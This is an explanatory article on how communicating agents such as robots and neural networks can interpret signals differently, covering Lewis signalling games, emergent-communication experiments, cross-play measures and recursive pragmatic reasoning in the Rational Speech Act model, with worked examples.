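# Recursive reasoning between communicating agents that interpret messages differently

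## Signals, lexicons and orders of reasoning

Communicating agents, such as people, animals, robots or computer programs, do not always give the same signal the same meaning. A signal is any word, symbol or other output that one agent sends and another receives, and its meaning depends entirely on how the agents use and interpret it. When they interpret it differently, recursive reasoning can help. The sender chooses a message by working out how the receiver will interpret it, and the receiver interprets the message by working out how the sender would have chosen it. Sometimes each also considers what the other expects of them. Philosophers, linguists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have built models of this reasoning.

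Suppose robot A can see whether a warehouse aisle is clear or blocked, and can flash a blue light or a yellow one. Robot B sees only the light, and either drives down the aisle or takes a detour. Both earn a point if B drives through a clear aisle or goes round a blocked one. Each robot learned the signals with an earlier partner. A learned to flash blue for "clear", but B learned that blue means "blocked". When the aisle is clear, A flashes blue and B takes an unnecessary detour. With only two lights, they also disagree about yellow, so when the aisle is blocked, A flashes yellow and B drives into the obstruction. The pair never scores, whereas B would be right half the time if it ignored the lights and tossed a coin.

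Both robots work correctly, since each would score perfectly with its old partner. They fail together because the sender and receiver interpret the same signal differently, a problem called semantic misalignment.

### Lewis's signalling game

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention*, set out to explain how words could have conventional meanings when nobody ever agreed on them. (The first agreement would have needed a language already.) Part of the answer was a game with the same structure as the robots' task. Chance picks a state s with probability p(s). The sender sees the state and sends a signal m. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. Write σ(m | s) for the probability that the sender uses m in state s, ρ(a | m) for the probability that the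 receiver answers m with act a, and a_s for the right act in s. The payoff that both players expect is then

U(σ, ρ) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_m σ(m | s) ρ(a_s | m).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells Lewis's own example. A sexton knows whether the British redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. The sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere goes home or rides out with the matching warning. Lewis calls such an arrangement a signalling system when the act always fits the state, so that U = 1.

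There is always more than one signaling system that works perfectly. In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) describes the smallest case, with two states, two signals and two acts. A sender that uses both signals can follow one of two rules: signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2, or the reverse. A receiver that uses both acts also has two possible rules. Of the four combinations, two earn 1 every time and two earn 0 every time. Robots A and B are in one of the combinations that earn 0, though each robot's rule would earn 1 every time with a matching partner.

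For any pair of strategies, relabelling the signals in the same way for both players only reorders the terms in the sum over m, so U does not change. With N states and N signals, this gives N! signalling systems, which is 2 for two states, 6 for three and more than 3.6 million for ten. Skyrms holds that this symmetry makes meaning in the model purely conventional. If a sender and a receiver come from two systems picked independently at random, the sender's signal for a given state leads to the right act with probability 1/N, the same as blind guessing. Researchers test for this mismatch by pairing agents from separate training runs, which they call cross-play.

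On Lewis's analysis, a convention is a regularity that people in a recurring situation follow because they expect the others to follow it, although another regularity would have worked if everyone had followed that instead. Lewis also requires all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Convention for One* (2026) says this is arguably still the received view in philosophy, but argues that a single individual can also have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves.

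There is less agreement about why a pair ends up with one system rather than another. Lewis appeals to chance, agreement, or salience (one option stands out), after which precedent takes over. Skyrms thinks chance is enough. Precedent can also be ambiguous, as an example from Lewis shows. Suppose I phoned you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you phone me and the line goes dead again. I could call back because I did last time, or you could because the original caller did. We both know the whole history but can still draw conflicting rules from it. Lewis replies that people mostly notice the same analogies, but there is much less reason to expect this of agents with different designs or training.

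### How a pair acquires a lexicon

Signalling systems can arise with very little intelligence on either side. In the learning rule that Skyrms describes, the sender keeps one urn for each state, holding balls marked with signals, and the receiver keeps one urn for each signal, holding balls marked with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The sender draws from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on the ball, and the receiver draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball. Each player then puts the ball back and, after a success, adds another like it. Say the first success comes when the aisle is clear and the light is blue. The chance of blue in a clear aisle rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance that the receiver drives on seeing blue. That makes another success with blue more likely, which adds more balls. For two equally likely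 states, two signals and two acts, this process provably reaches a signalling system with probability one, though which system it reaches depends on luck in the early rounds.

With three or more states, the process can also get stuck, as *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) describes. With three states, two signals can both come to stand for state A, which leaves the third to cover B and C. When the receiver gets the third signal, it does act B with probability q and act C with probability 1 − q. If the states are equally likely, the success rate is (1 + q + 1 − q)/3 = 2/3 whatever q is, and neither player can do better by changing alone. Two sender-receiver pairs can therefore differ in more than their labels, since one may have separate signals for B and C while the other uses a single signal for both.

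Neural networks learn by a different mechanism, usually in a referential game, where a speaker sees a target and sends a signal from which a listener must pick the target out. The version in Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, runs as follows:

1. The game draws two images at random and makes one of them the target.
2. The sender network receives both images and the information about which is the target.
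3. It picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary whose symbols mean nothing at the start.
4. The receiver network gets the symbol and the two images in random order, and points to one.
5. Both networks get 1 if it is the target, 0 if not.

The two networks share no weights and learn only from success. Since a discrete symbol blocks the ordinary flow of gradients from receiver to sender, Lazaridou and colleagues use REINFORCE, which shifts each network's parameters θ in proportion to R ∇ log π_θ(choice), where R is the reward and π_θ(choice) is the probability the network gave to the choice it made. Choices that preceded a reward become more probable, much as with the balls. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews emergent communication, the study of signalling systems that agents develop through interaction instead of being given. It describes the other common method,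 the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the hard choice of a symbol with a smooth approximation during training so that the receiver's error can correct the sender directly. With either method, the reward depends on the final choice and not on which symbol carried it, so Lewis's symmetry remains, apart from any biases in the networks and images.

A lexicon is an agent's own table of which signals go with which states, objects or actions, and how strongly. For an urn learner one can read it off by dividing the count of each kind of ball by the urn's total. In one run that Barrett prints in full, the urn for state A ended with 333,688 balls for one signal and 5 for the other two together, so that row of the table is close to a 1 and two 0s. A network stores no such table, but an observer can build one by counting which symbols it sends for which targets. Here are lexicons for the two robots, with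 some noise added:

| State of the aisle | A: blue | A: yellow | B: blue | B: yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Blocked | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A sender reads along a row to choose a light, and a receiver reads down a column to infer the state. If A signals to a partner who has the same table as A, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If A signals to B, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

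The table is limited because it treats every signal as an unbroken unit, as do the standard urn learners. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that these learners coordinate well enough but fail to retain the partial information that a message's components carry, and it constructs models that do retain it.

### Common ground

The robots lack common ground, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as background knowledge that the participants in an interaction presume they share. This may be an understanding of the physical world, a vocabulary or a representation of the matter at hand. The paper, a research agenda for building machines that cooperate, treats common ground as the first component of communication, needed even when interests coincide completely and the channel has no limits, because without any, "all signals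 will be meaningless".

Common ground takes effort to build and saves effort later, so the right amount depends on the use. Divers agree on a few hand signs with exact meanings, while American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but can express almost anything. Dafoe and colleagues describe emergent communication as the question of how machines might bootstrap common ground between themselves. Two networks in a referential game do this, but they share the resulting common ground only with each other.

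The word "presume" matters in the definition because A and B each act as though the other had the same table, unaware that they have no language in common. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) separates two errors that are easily confused here. In perspective-taking failure, an agent reads or writes from its own viewpoint even though the other's is available to it. In common-ground overestimation, an agent wrongly assumes that the background is shared. The robots commit the second error, so telling A to consider B's point of view would not help until A had some evidence of what that point of view was.

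### Orders of reasoning

Theory of mind is an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants or will do. In a program, a "belief" may be just a stored probability. The order, or depth, of the reasoning is the number of times an agent nests one agent's model inside another's. Suppose each robot has an accurate copy of the other's lexicon, the noise is gone, and the aisle is clear. Should A flash blue?

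- **Order zero: what I take it to mean.** Blue means "clear" in A's lexicon. A flashes blue and models no one.
- **Order one: what I think you take it to mean.** B's lexicon pairs blue with "blocked". A flashes yellow.
- **Order two: what I think you think I mean.** A's model of B now contains B's model of A. B has a copy of A's lexicon, so B will take A's blue to mean "clear". A goes back to blue.

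B can go through the same steps from the other end. At order zero it reads the light from its own lexicon. At order one it reads the light from A's lexicon, on the assumption that A models no one. At order two it assumes that A has already translated into B's lexicon, and so reads from its own again. The outcomes follow directly:

| | B at order zero | B at order one | B at order two |
|---|---|---|---|
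| **A at order zero** | fails | succeeds | fails |
| **A at order one** | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| **A at order two** | fails | succeeds | fails |

In the middle cell, communication fails even though both robots know each other's lexicon perfectly. Each switches to the other's lexicon, so they still use different ones. Only one robot should translate while the other keeps its own lexicon, but knowing both lexicons doesn't determine which should do so. If the two lexicons had been the same from the start, every cell would read "succeeds".

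Lewis described this regress in terms of replication, in which I work out what you will do by reproducing your reasoning, which may include your reproduction of mine. *Convention* numbers the orders one higher than the usual count for theory of mind, because it calls an ordinary expectation about the world "first-order" and an expectation about someone else's expectation second-order. Lewis says that replication happens inside one person's head, without any exchange between people, and calls the participants "windowless monads doing our best to mirror each other". It also stops early, because people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order. When expectations of several orders all support the same act, each is a separate reason for it and makes the choice firmer, but the robots' expectations at different orders support different acts.

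Dafoe and colleagues describe another case in which deeper reasoning leaves agents worse off, this time when their interests partly conflict. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they know the number of rounds, know that they know it, and so on for as many levels as there are rounds, reasoning backward from the last round leads them to betray each other from the first. With fewer levels, this reasoning cannot reach the first round, and cooperation can survive.

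### Three ways to differ

The robots began with different lexicons. They were in the same aisle and used the same two lights, but their tables gave the lights opposite meanings. A robot can fix this mismatch by learning about its partner's table or by changing its own.

Agents that share a lexicon can still misunderstand each other if they perceive different things. Suppose both robots agree that yellow means "blocked", but A's camera picks up a cable on the floor that B's scanner misses. A flashes yellow, and B arrives and detects no obstacle. Correcting the lexicons would not help, because they already match. A has to signal about things that B can detect, just as a speaker has to describe an object to a colour-blind listener by something other than its colour. Lazaridou and colleagues build a mild form of this difference into one variant of their game, where the sender might see a Chihuahua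 and the receiver a Boston terrier, so they can coordinate only on "dog".

Agents that have both of these things right can still fail if they reason to different depths. A, at order two, and B, at order zero, see the same aisle, and A has B's lexicon. They fail because A assumes that B takes a step of reasoning that B does not take. A needs an estimate of how far B reasons, which a lexicon does not provide.

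All three produce a score of zero, so a failed round alone does not show which one caused it. A successful round can also mislead. Suppose A flashes yellow to send B round by the left, but B reads yellow as "go round by the right". If both detours avoid the obstruction, the pair still earns its point. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) is named after such cases, in which agents coordinate while their interpretations stay misaligned.

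## How agents come to read the same message differently

### Arbitrary labels

Chance in training alone can give two agents different lexicons. In the simplest case, with k equally likely states, k signals and k acts, there are k! signalling systems, or perfect codes. If training gives each sender-receiver pair one of these at random, a sender from one pair and a receiver from another have the same code with probability 1/k!.

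Two different codes may still agree on some states. They agree on each of the k states with probability 1/k, so the expected number of states they agree on is k × 1/k = 1, however large k is.

For k = 3, let the warehouse aisle be clear, blocked or wet, and add a red light. Robot A flashes blue for clear, yellow for blocked and red for wet. Robot B comes from another pair and has one of six codes:

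| B reads blue as | B reads yellow as | B reads red as | States that come through |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | blocked | wet | 3 |
| clear | wet | blocked | 1 |
| blocked | clear | wet | 1 |
| wet | blocked | clear | 1 |
| blocked | wet | clear | 0 |
| wet | clear | blocked | 0 |

One of the six codes agrees fully. Across the table, 6 of the 18 states are communicated correctly, which is the expected 1/3. No code gets exactly two states right, because once two lights match, the remaining light must match the remaining state.

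To measure this in trained agents, researchers put every agent with every other. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners, writes the results as a matrix with entries X_ij = J(π_i, π_j), where π_i is agent i's policy (its rule for acting) and J is the return that the two earn together. In a signalling game, let i be the pair that supplies the sender and j the pair that supplies the receiver. For n pairs, the two scores are

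self-play = (1/n) Σ_i X_ii,  cross-play = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} X_ij.

With three states and perfect codes, self-play is 1 and cross-play should come out near 1/3.

Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, computed the same kind of average for neural networks that draw their messages. The receiver gets a sketch and ten images, and picks the image from the same class as the sender's target. Kim trained 16 agents in isolation, each learning to interpret its own drawings, and stopped when they reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits or 60% on small photographs. On other agents' drawings they scored 22.9% and 15.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. Because Kim fixed the agents' accuracy on their own drawings in advance, the drop must come from mismatched codes rather than poor skill. The agents may have beaten chance because a sketch can resemble its target, whereas symbols can swap meanings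 almost freely. Population training and Other-Play, a method that discourages codes based on arbitrary labels, aim to narrow the gap.

The 1/k! result assumes that training favours no code over another, which real learners can violate. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, simulated learners that consider their signals in a fixed order. In 10,000 runs with five unequally likely states, the first signal came to stand for the most common state in 47.5% of runs, and for each of the next two most common states in more than 20%. Because the learners share this bias, two separate runs would agree about that signal with probability at least 0.475² + 0.2² + 0.2² ≈ 0.31, compared with 0.2 under the uniform assumption.

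The result also assumes perfect codes, which the simple urn learners often fail to reach. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that about 9% of runs fail with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight. These failures lower self-play success but don't change average cross-play success. With k equally likely states and randomly labeled signals, a stranger's signal is equally likely to be any of the k signals, whatever the state. The receiver's probabilities of choosing each act after a given signal sum to 1, so the probability of the right act, averaged over states, is still 1/k.

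### Different senses and changing codes

When agents divide up the world differently, no table matching one agent's signals to the other's can fully translate between them. Such a table would be enough if they only used different labels for the same categories. Imagine four objects: a red ball, a red box, a green ball and a green box. One pair of agents has colour cameras and learned to signal x for red and y for green. Another pair has only touch sensors and learned x for ball and y for box. If a sender with a camera meets a receiver with touch sensors, the receiver interprets the signal correctly for the red ball and the green box but wrongly for the other two objects. Swapping x and y only reverses which two objects it gets wrong.

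Experiments on perception have been less common than experiments on labels, partly because many models gave their agents a fixed, pre-trained image network. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) systematically varied the agents' visual processing to relate differences in what agents perceive to differences in the codes they develop.

Codes also change over time. If a sender and receiver both change what a signal means, their success rate can stay the same, so reward doesn't preserve the old meaning. Kim describes language drift as a protocol moving away from meanings an outsider could interpret as agents adapt to each other.

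Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, measured how contact between two communities of agents changed their protocols. In their game, two networks each see half of an image and both try to pick the right caption out of ten. The researchers trained the communities separately, then let some members of each play with members of the other. When one community was larger, its agents from before the contact could still communicate almost perfectly with its agents from after it. In the smaller community, the same test gave results little better than chance. Communities of equal size ended up with a new protocol that was simpler than either original. A lexicon that accurately described a partner in the smaller community before contact would have been badly wrong afterwards.

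### Objectives that leave meanings open

Agents may also group things in ways that make no sense to anyone else, because the training objective does not require sensible groups. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli et al., NeurIPS 2024) compares two common objectives. In discrimination, the referential game, the receiver picks the target from a set of candidates. In reconstruction, the receiver gets only the message and is trained to produce an output that minimizes the squared distance to the target.

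Consider the best possible receiver in the discrimination game. It knows which message the sender gives to each input, so it rules out every candidate that would have had a different message and divides its guess equally among those that remain. If r candidates remain, it gives the target probability 1/r and its loss is log r. What matters, then, is how often a distractor shares the target's message. That depends on how many inputs each message covers, weighted by how common they are, but not at all on which inputs they are. With a single distractor, the sender's objective reduces to minimising

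Σ_m P(m)²,

where P(m) is the probability that the sender uses message m. The sum is smallest when all messages are equally common. Ben Zion and colleagues prove the general result: if the number of messages is finite, any sender that uses them all equally often can reach the lowest possible loss with a suitable receiver. Even messages handed out at random will do. (The sender has to draw lots once and keep to the result, so that the receiver can learn it. A new random message every time would tell the receiver nothing.)

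Their counterexample uses twelve equally likely numbers, 1 to 6 and −1 to −6, and six messages, each covering a number and its negative. A random distractor shares the target's message one time in six, and the receiver then has to guess between the two at random. It is therefore right with probability 5/6 + 1/12 = 11/12, and no code does better. Yet numbers with the same message have only their distance from zero in common. The variance of the twelve numbers is 91/6, or about 15.2, and the average variance within a message is the same. The code therefore fails the test that Ben Zion and colleagues call semantic consistency, which requires two inputs with the same message to be closer on average than two inputs picked at random.

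A code that pairs neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) also scores 11/12, but its variance within a message is only 0.25. There are 10,395 ways to divide twelve numbers into pairs and 6! = 720 ways to label each division, so nearly 7.5 million codes tie for the best score. Only the 720 labellings of the neighbour code are optimal for reconstruction. Reconstruction determines which inputs share a message but not which message they get, because relabelling the messages does not change the loss.

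Trained networks developed less arbitrary codes than the theorem allows. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents with four-symbol messages, a vocabulary of ten symbols and 40 distractors. Their baseline kept the number of inputs per message but shuffled which inputs got which message. On images of coloured shapes, the variance among inputs sharing a message was 18% below this baseline after discrimination training and 48% below it after reconstruction training. On handwritten digits, it was 31% and 64% below. Yet the discrimination agents picked out the target among the shapes 62% of the time, against 32% for the reconstruction agents, so a code that works better for the task can be harder for an outsider to interpret. The theorem also assumes that the receiver can compute any function and that distractors are drawn independently. If the distractors come only from classes other than the target's,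 the objective does reward using each message for a single class.

There were signs of the problem in earlier experiments. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied the two-image game of Lazaridou and colleagues and found that the agents' internal representations of images matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what kinds of objects the images showed. The agents could even play the game with images of random noise. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that such agents may be computing something like a hash code, a short code based on low-level features, possibly individual pixels. A person who watched a few rounds and decided that a symbol meant "dog" could easily be wrong.

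### Successful misunderstandings

Agents that train together can also succeed despite interpreting messages in incompatible ways. *Successful Misunderstandings* tested this in an extreme case of different perception, with the two agents in separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and opens or closes a switch. The sender never finds out which action the receiver took. Both then get the same reward, 1 or −1, but neither knows the rule that determines it. Each run of the experiment randomly used one of two rules, either that opening is right for red and closing is right for green, or the reverse.

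Agents take turns in both roles, and each keeps separate tables for sending and receiving. After a round with reward r, the sender updates its value for the signal c and the state s that it saw, and the receiver updates its value for the signal and the act a that it chose:

V_send(c, s) ← V_send(c, s) + r,  V_receive(c, a) ← V_receive(c, a) + r.

An agent sending a signal considers those it values more for the current state than for any other state, and is more likely to pick the ones it values more highly. If there are none, it invents a signal. An agent receiving a signal picks an act in the same way. The rate of random exploration starts at 20% and falls to zero over the first 5,000 rounds. Agents forget signals they have not used in their last 20 rounds.

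The two tables allow the following outcome. Suppose the rule is "open for red, close for green". Early on, A sees red and sends x, B opens the switch, and both get 1. A now values x for red, and B values opening on x. Later B is the sender. Its sending table has no entry for x yet, and it happens to send x for green. A closes the switch and both get 1 again. B now values x for green, and A values closing on x. If they do the same with y the other way round, they settle here:

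| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver's act | Reward | What the sender would do on receiving that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | x | B opens | 1 | close |
| A | green | y | B closes | 1 | open |
| B | red | y | A opens | 1 | close |
| B | green | x | A closes | 1 | open |

A and B always win, yet neither would understand its own messages. A will therefore mispredict B every time if it reasons recursively in the obvious way, by asking what A itself would do on receiving x. A would also draw the wrong conclusion about the world. After seeing red, sending x and getting its reward, it would assume that B closed, as A would have, and infer that closing is right for red.

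One could object that nothing here is a misunderstanding. Each direction is a perfect signalling system in Lewis's sense, much as two people can converse while each speaks their own language and understands the other's. The study's case for the word rests on its measure Intent Met, the share of rounds in which the sender would have chosen the same act as the receiver on getting that signal. A second measure, Suc. Mis., is the share of rounds that earn a reward although the intent was not met. (In the published results the two always add up to 1, even early in training when about a tenth of rounds or more failed, so Suc. Mis. seems to count all rounds with unmet intent. This makes little difference once the agents almost always succeed.)

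Each run had two phases of 10,000 rounds. In the first, the agents learned with their original partners. In the second, they met new ones: either a newcomer joined, or agents that had not been allowed to play each other could now do so. The averages over 1,000 runs at the end of each phase were:

| Agents in phase 1 | Phase 1: reward | Phase 1: Intent Met | Phase 1: Suc. Mis. | Change in phase 2 | Phase 2: reward | Phase 2: Intent Met | Phase 2: Suc. Mis. |
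|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 | A third joins | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Three, all playing each other | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Three, two of them kept apart | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | All play each other | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

In about 40% of two-agent runs the intent was met nearly always, and in another 40% almost never, so the average of 0.49 does not describe a typical pair. Agents with shared readings adapted to the newcomer, while those with opposite readings did not recover in another 10,000 rounds. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so an average of 0.80 means that about 90% of rounds succeeded. The failures were concentrated in the misaligned runs.

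Suppose agent A sends with code S_A and reads with code R_A. Perfect success between A and B requires R_B = S_A and R_A = S_B, but neither condition connects S_A to R_A. Adding a third agent C that plays with both creates that connection. A's signals have to work for C, so S_A = R_C; B's have to work for C, so R_C = S_B; and B's have to work for A, so S_B = R_A. Therefore S_A = R_A, which means A must read signals the way it sends them, and the same holds for B and C. If A and B never play each other, S_B = R_A is no longer required, and an agent can still send with one code and read with the opposite one. Likewise, a late newcomer cannot fix a misaligned pair, because A and B send with opposite codes and the newcomer cannot read both correctly if they keep to the same two signals.

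The study concludes that agents come to share readings only if there are at least three of them and each can play every other. The result was the same with unequal rewards and with three states and acts. Having more than two agents was not enough by itself. When four agents were split into two groups and played only with members of the other group, about half the runs still ended in successful misunderstandings. The algebra suggests that agents need not all be able to play each other, since a ring of five agents that play only their neighbours would also force each agent to interpret messages the same way it sends them, but the experiments did not test such a ring.

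Neural networks behave similarly. Graesser and colleagues had each of their agents play the caption game with a copy of itself. Agents trained in twos did well with each other but fell to 10%, pure chance, with themselves. In communities of three or more, agents did as well with themselves as with others. (The paper calls an agent's game with itself "self-play" and its game with a training partner "cross-play", which is not how most of the literature uses the terms.)

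### What the measures detect

The following cases all use the two lights and the switch, and the rule is "open for red, close for green". The last column shows whether a different signal would have changed what the receiver did.

| Pair | Rounds won | Same signal for the same light? | Intent Met | Does the signal change the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both send and read with one code | 100% | yes | 100% | yes |
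| Each has its own code, and they are opposites | 0% | no | 0% | yes |
| Successful misunderstanding | 100% | no | 0% | yes |
| Two agents that learned opposite sending and reading codes from the same third agent | 0% | yes | 100% | yes |
| Both send the same code but always open the switch | 50% | yes | 100% | no |

Rounds won and Intent Met together distinguish the first row from the others, but no single column does. A pair that always fails still gets a full score on Intent Met.

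Reward shows whether a pair of agents does its task. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) accepts it as an adequate measure of communication in pure referential games, where agents can only send and interpret signals. In other games it can mislead. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), one agent sees a fruit, the other sees two tools, and they have to choose the better tool for the fruit. Agents without memory chose correctly 96.9% of the time when they could exchange messages. Without messages they still managed 84.8%, because some tools are better for most fruit. Someone who saw only the 84.8% might well have credited it to communication.

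**Cross-play**, which pairs agents that did not train together, exposes codes that work only between training partners, provided the new pairs have to use the codes that differ. This includes cases where training partners succeed despite interpreting messages differently. A low score does not identify the cause of the failure, and an average of 1/3 can conceal pairs that score 1 and pairs that score 0. The result also depends on which agents are paired. Agents from repeated runs of one program may share biases that a person or a different program lacks, so they can do well with each other and still fail with other partners.

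**Agreement of lexicons** compares the agents' codes directly. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) uses population coherence, the probability that two agents utter the same symbol for the same scene. This would reveal the successful misunderstanding in the third row, which reward does not detect. But it covers only what agents send, so the pair in the fourth row gets a perfect score and loses every round. It can also be too strict, because two agents that prefer different synonyms may understand each other perfectly. And it requires access to both agents' signals for the same scenes, which an agent that has just met a stranger does not have. Certified vocabularies are one attempt to avoid this requirement.

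**Tests of influence** ask whether messages do anything at all. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the other agent does. A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

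In one experiment, two agents were trained on small games whose payoffs changed at random every round. In games with two actions each, speaker consistency was 0.202, and the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. The experimenters then trained the agents again, replacing every message with a random one before it arrived so that communication could not help. Speaker consistency was still 0.198. Messages and actions were correlated because the networks computed both from the same internal features. With separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

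To detect listening, one has to intervene by holding the situation fixed, changing the message and seeing whether the other agent's action changes. Lowe and colleagues call their measure of this effect the causal influence of communication. In 89% of test games with two actions, and 99.9% of those with eight, it was within 2% of its value for messages with no effect. Observing which messages and actions occur together is not enough. If A truthfully announces its move and B always gives the best reply, B is listening closely, but when the payoffs are random, B's replies to any one message average out and the correlation disappears.

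Bouchacourt and Baroni use a similar test in the fruit and tools game. Their Message Effect compares the receiver's next behaviour z after the actual message with its average behaviour p̃(z) over substituted messages:

ME = Σ_z p(z | m) log [p(z | m) / p̃(z)].

With the channel open, agents without memory influenced each other in 88% of games, compared with 1.4% when it was closed. The two agents still developed different idiolects, even though they had the same design and swapped roles at random. A large effect shows only that the receiver responds to the message. In the original two-light warehouse without noise, B's route depends entirely on A's light, so the Message Effect is log 2, the maximum for two equally likely lights, but B takes the wrong route every time.

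## Recursive reasoning with fixed lexicons

The agents so far have mostly followed their codes without considering why a partner chose one signal over another, but people often do consider this. Someone who hears "I ate some of the cookies" usually concludes that a few are left. The sentence would also be true if the speaker had eaten them all, but then the speaker would have said "all". The best-known mathematical model of this inference is the Rational Speech Act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In its basic form, each agent has one fixed lexicon and reasons as though its partner had the same one. A small case can be worked out by hand to show what happens when the partner's lexicon is different.

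### The speaker and listener formulas

The setting is a referential game in which the speaker sends one word. Smith, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, start from a literal listener, L0, which reads the word straight from its lexicon:

L0(o | w) ∝ ℓ(w, o) P(o).

Here o is an object and w is a word. P(o) is the probability that o is the target before the listener hears anything, and ℓ(w, o) is the lexicon's entry for how strongly w goes with o. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each object by the total over all objects gives probabilities that add up to 1.

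The first-order speaker, S1, chooses a word by working out what L0 would make of it:

S1(w | o) ∝ exp(λ [log L0(o | w) − c(w)]).

The term c(w) is the effort of producing the word, and λ sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word available. The expression equals L0(o | w)^λ × e^(−λc(w)), so if λ = 1 and words take no effort to produce, the speaker uses each word in proportion to L0's chance of finding the target from it. Smith and colleagues say that such a speaker "soft-maximizes" the listener's accuracy, meaning that it uses better words more often but not always the best one. It never uses a word that would lead L0 to rule out the target.

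A pragmatic listener, L2, inverts this speaker by Bayes' rule. It considers how likely S1 would have been to say the word for each object:

L2(o | w) ∝ S1(w | o) P(o).

The subscripts are orders of reasoning. L0 models no one, S1 models L0, and L2 models S1. Replacing L0 with L2 in the speaker's formula gives S3, replacing S1 with S3 in the listener's formula gives L4, and so on. (Some authors number speakers and listeners separately and call the pragmatic listener L1 instead of L2.) The lexicon appears only in L0's formula, so it affects every higher agent through L0.

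A pair's success rate is the expected payoff U from Lewis's game, with words as the signals and objects as the states.

The formulas don't set a stopping point for the recursion. Once the listener is L2, S3 is a better speaker than S1, and L4 is then a better listener than L2. One could continue until neither agent's strategy changes, but Smith and colleagues point out that the result may be far from the best strategies the pair could have. They also cite evidence that a few steps describe people's behaviour in language games well, and they stop at a small fixed number. According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), studies of human communication have mostly used L0 and L2 as listeners and S1 and S3 as speakers. The speaker's formula also requires a sum over everything the speaker could have said, which is an infinite set in a natural language,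 so researchers have to approximate it.

### Two faces and two words

Suppose there are two equally likely faces. Face A has glasses, and face B has glasses and a hat. The words are "glasses" and "hat", each with a cost term of 0, and λ = 1. The speaker and listener share a lexicon that assigns 1 if a word fits a face and 0 otherwise.

"Glasses" fits both faces, so the literal listener, L0, gives each face a probability of 1/2. "Hat" fits only B, so L0 picks B with certainty.

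For face A, "glasses" scores 1/2 and "hat" scores 0, so the first-order speaker, S1, always says "glasses". For face B, "glasses" scores 1/2 and "hat" scores 1, so S1 says "glasses" with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3 and "hat" with probability 2/3.

When the target is A, the speaker says "glasses" and the literal listener L0 guesses right half the time. When the target is B, L0 guesses right with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. L0's average success rate over the two targets is (1/2 + 5/6)/2 = 2/3.

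S1 says "glasses" with probability 1 for A and 1/3 for B. On hearing "glasses", the pragmatic listener L2 divides each of these by their sum, 4/3, which gives A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4. On hearing "hat", L2 picks B, since S1 never says "hat" for A.

The probability of success with the pragmatic listener is 3/4 for A and 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1 = 3/4 for B, so the average is also 3/4.

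The extra step raises success from 2/3 to 3/4, although success on B alone falls slightly. The inference is the same as in the cookie example. "Glasses", like "some", is true in both cases, while "hat", like "all", is true in only one, so a speaker who meant B would probably have said "hat".

Message costs weaken this inference. If "hat" has a cost of log 2 (about 0.69), its score for face B falls from 1 to 1/2, so S1 says "glasses" and "hat" equally often for B. L2's probability for A on hearing "glasses" then drops from 3/4 to 2/3, because the cost gives the speaker another reason to avoid "hat".

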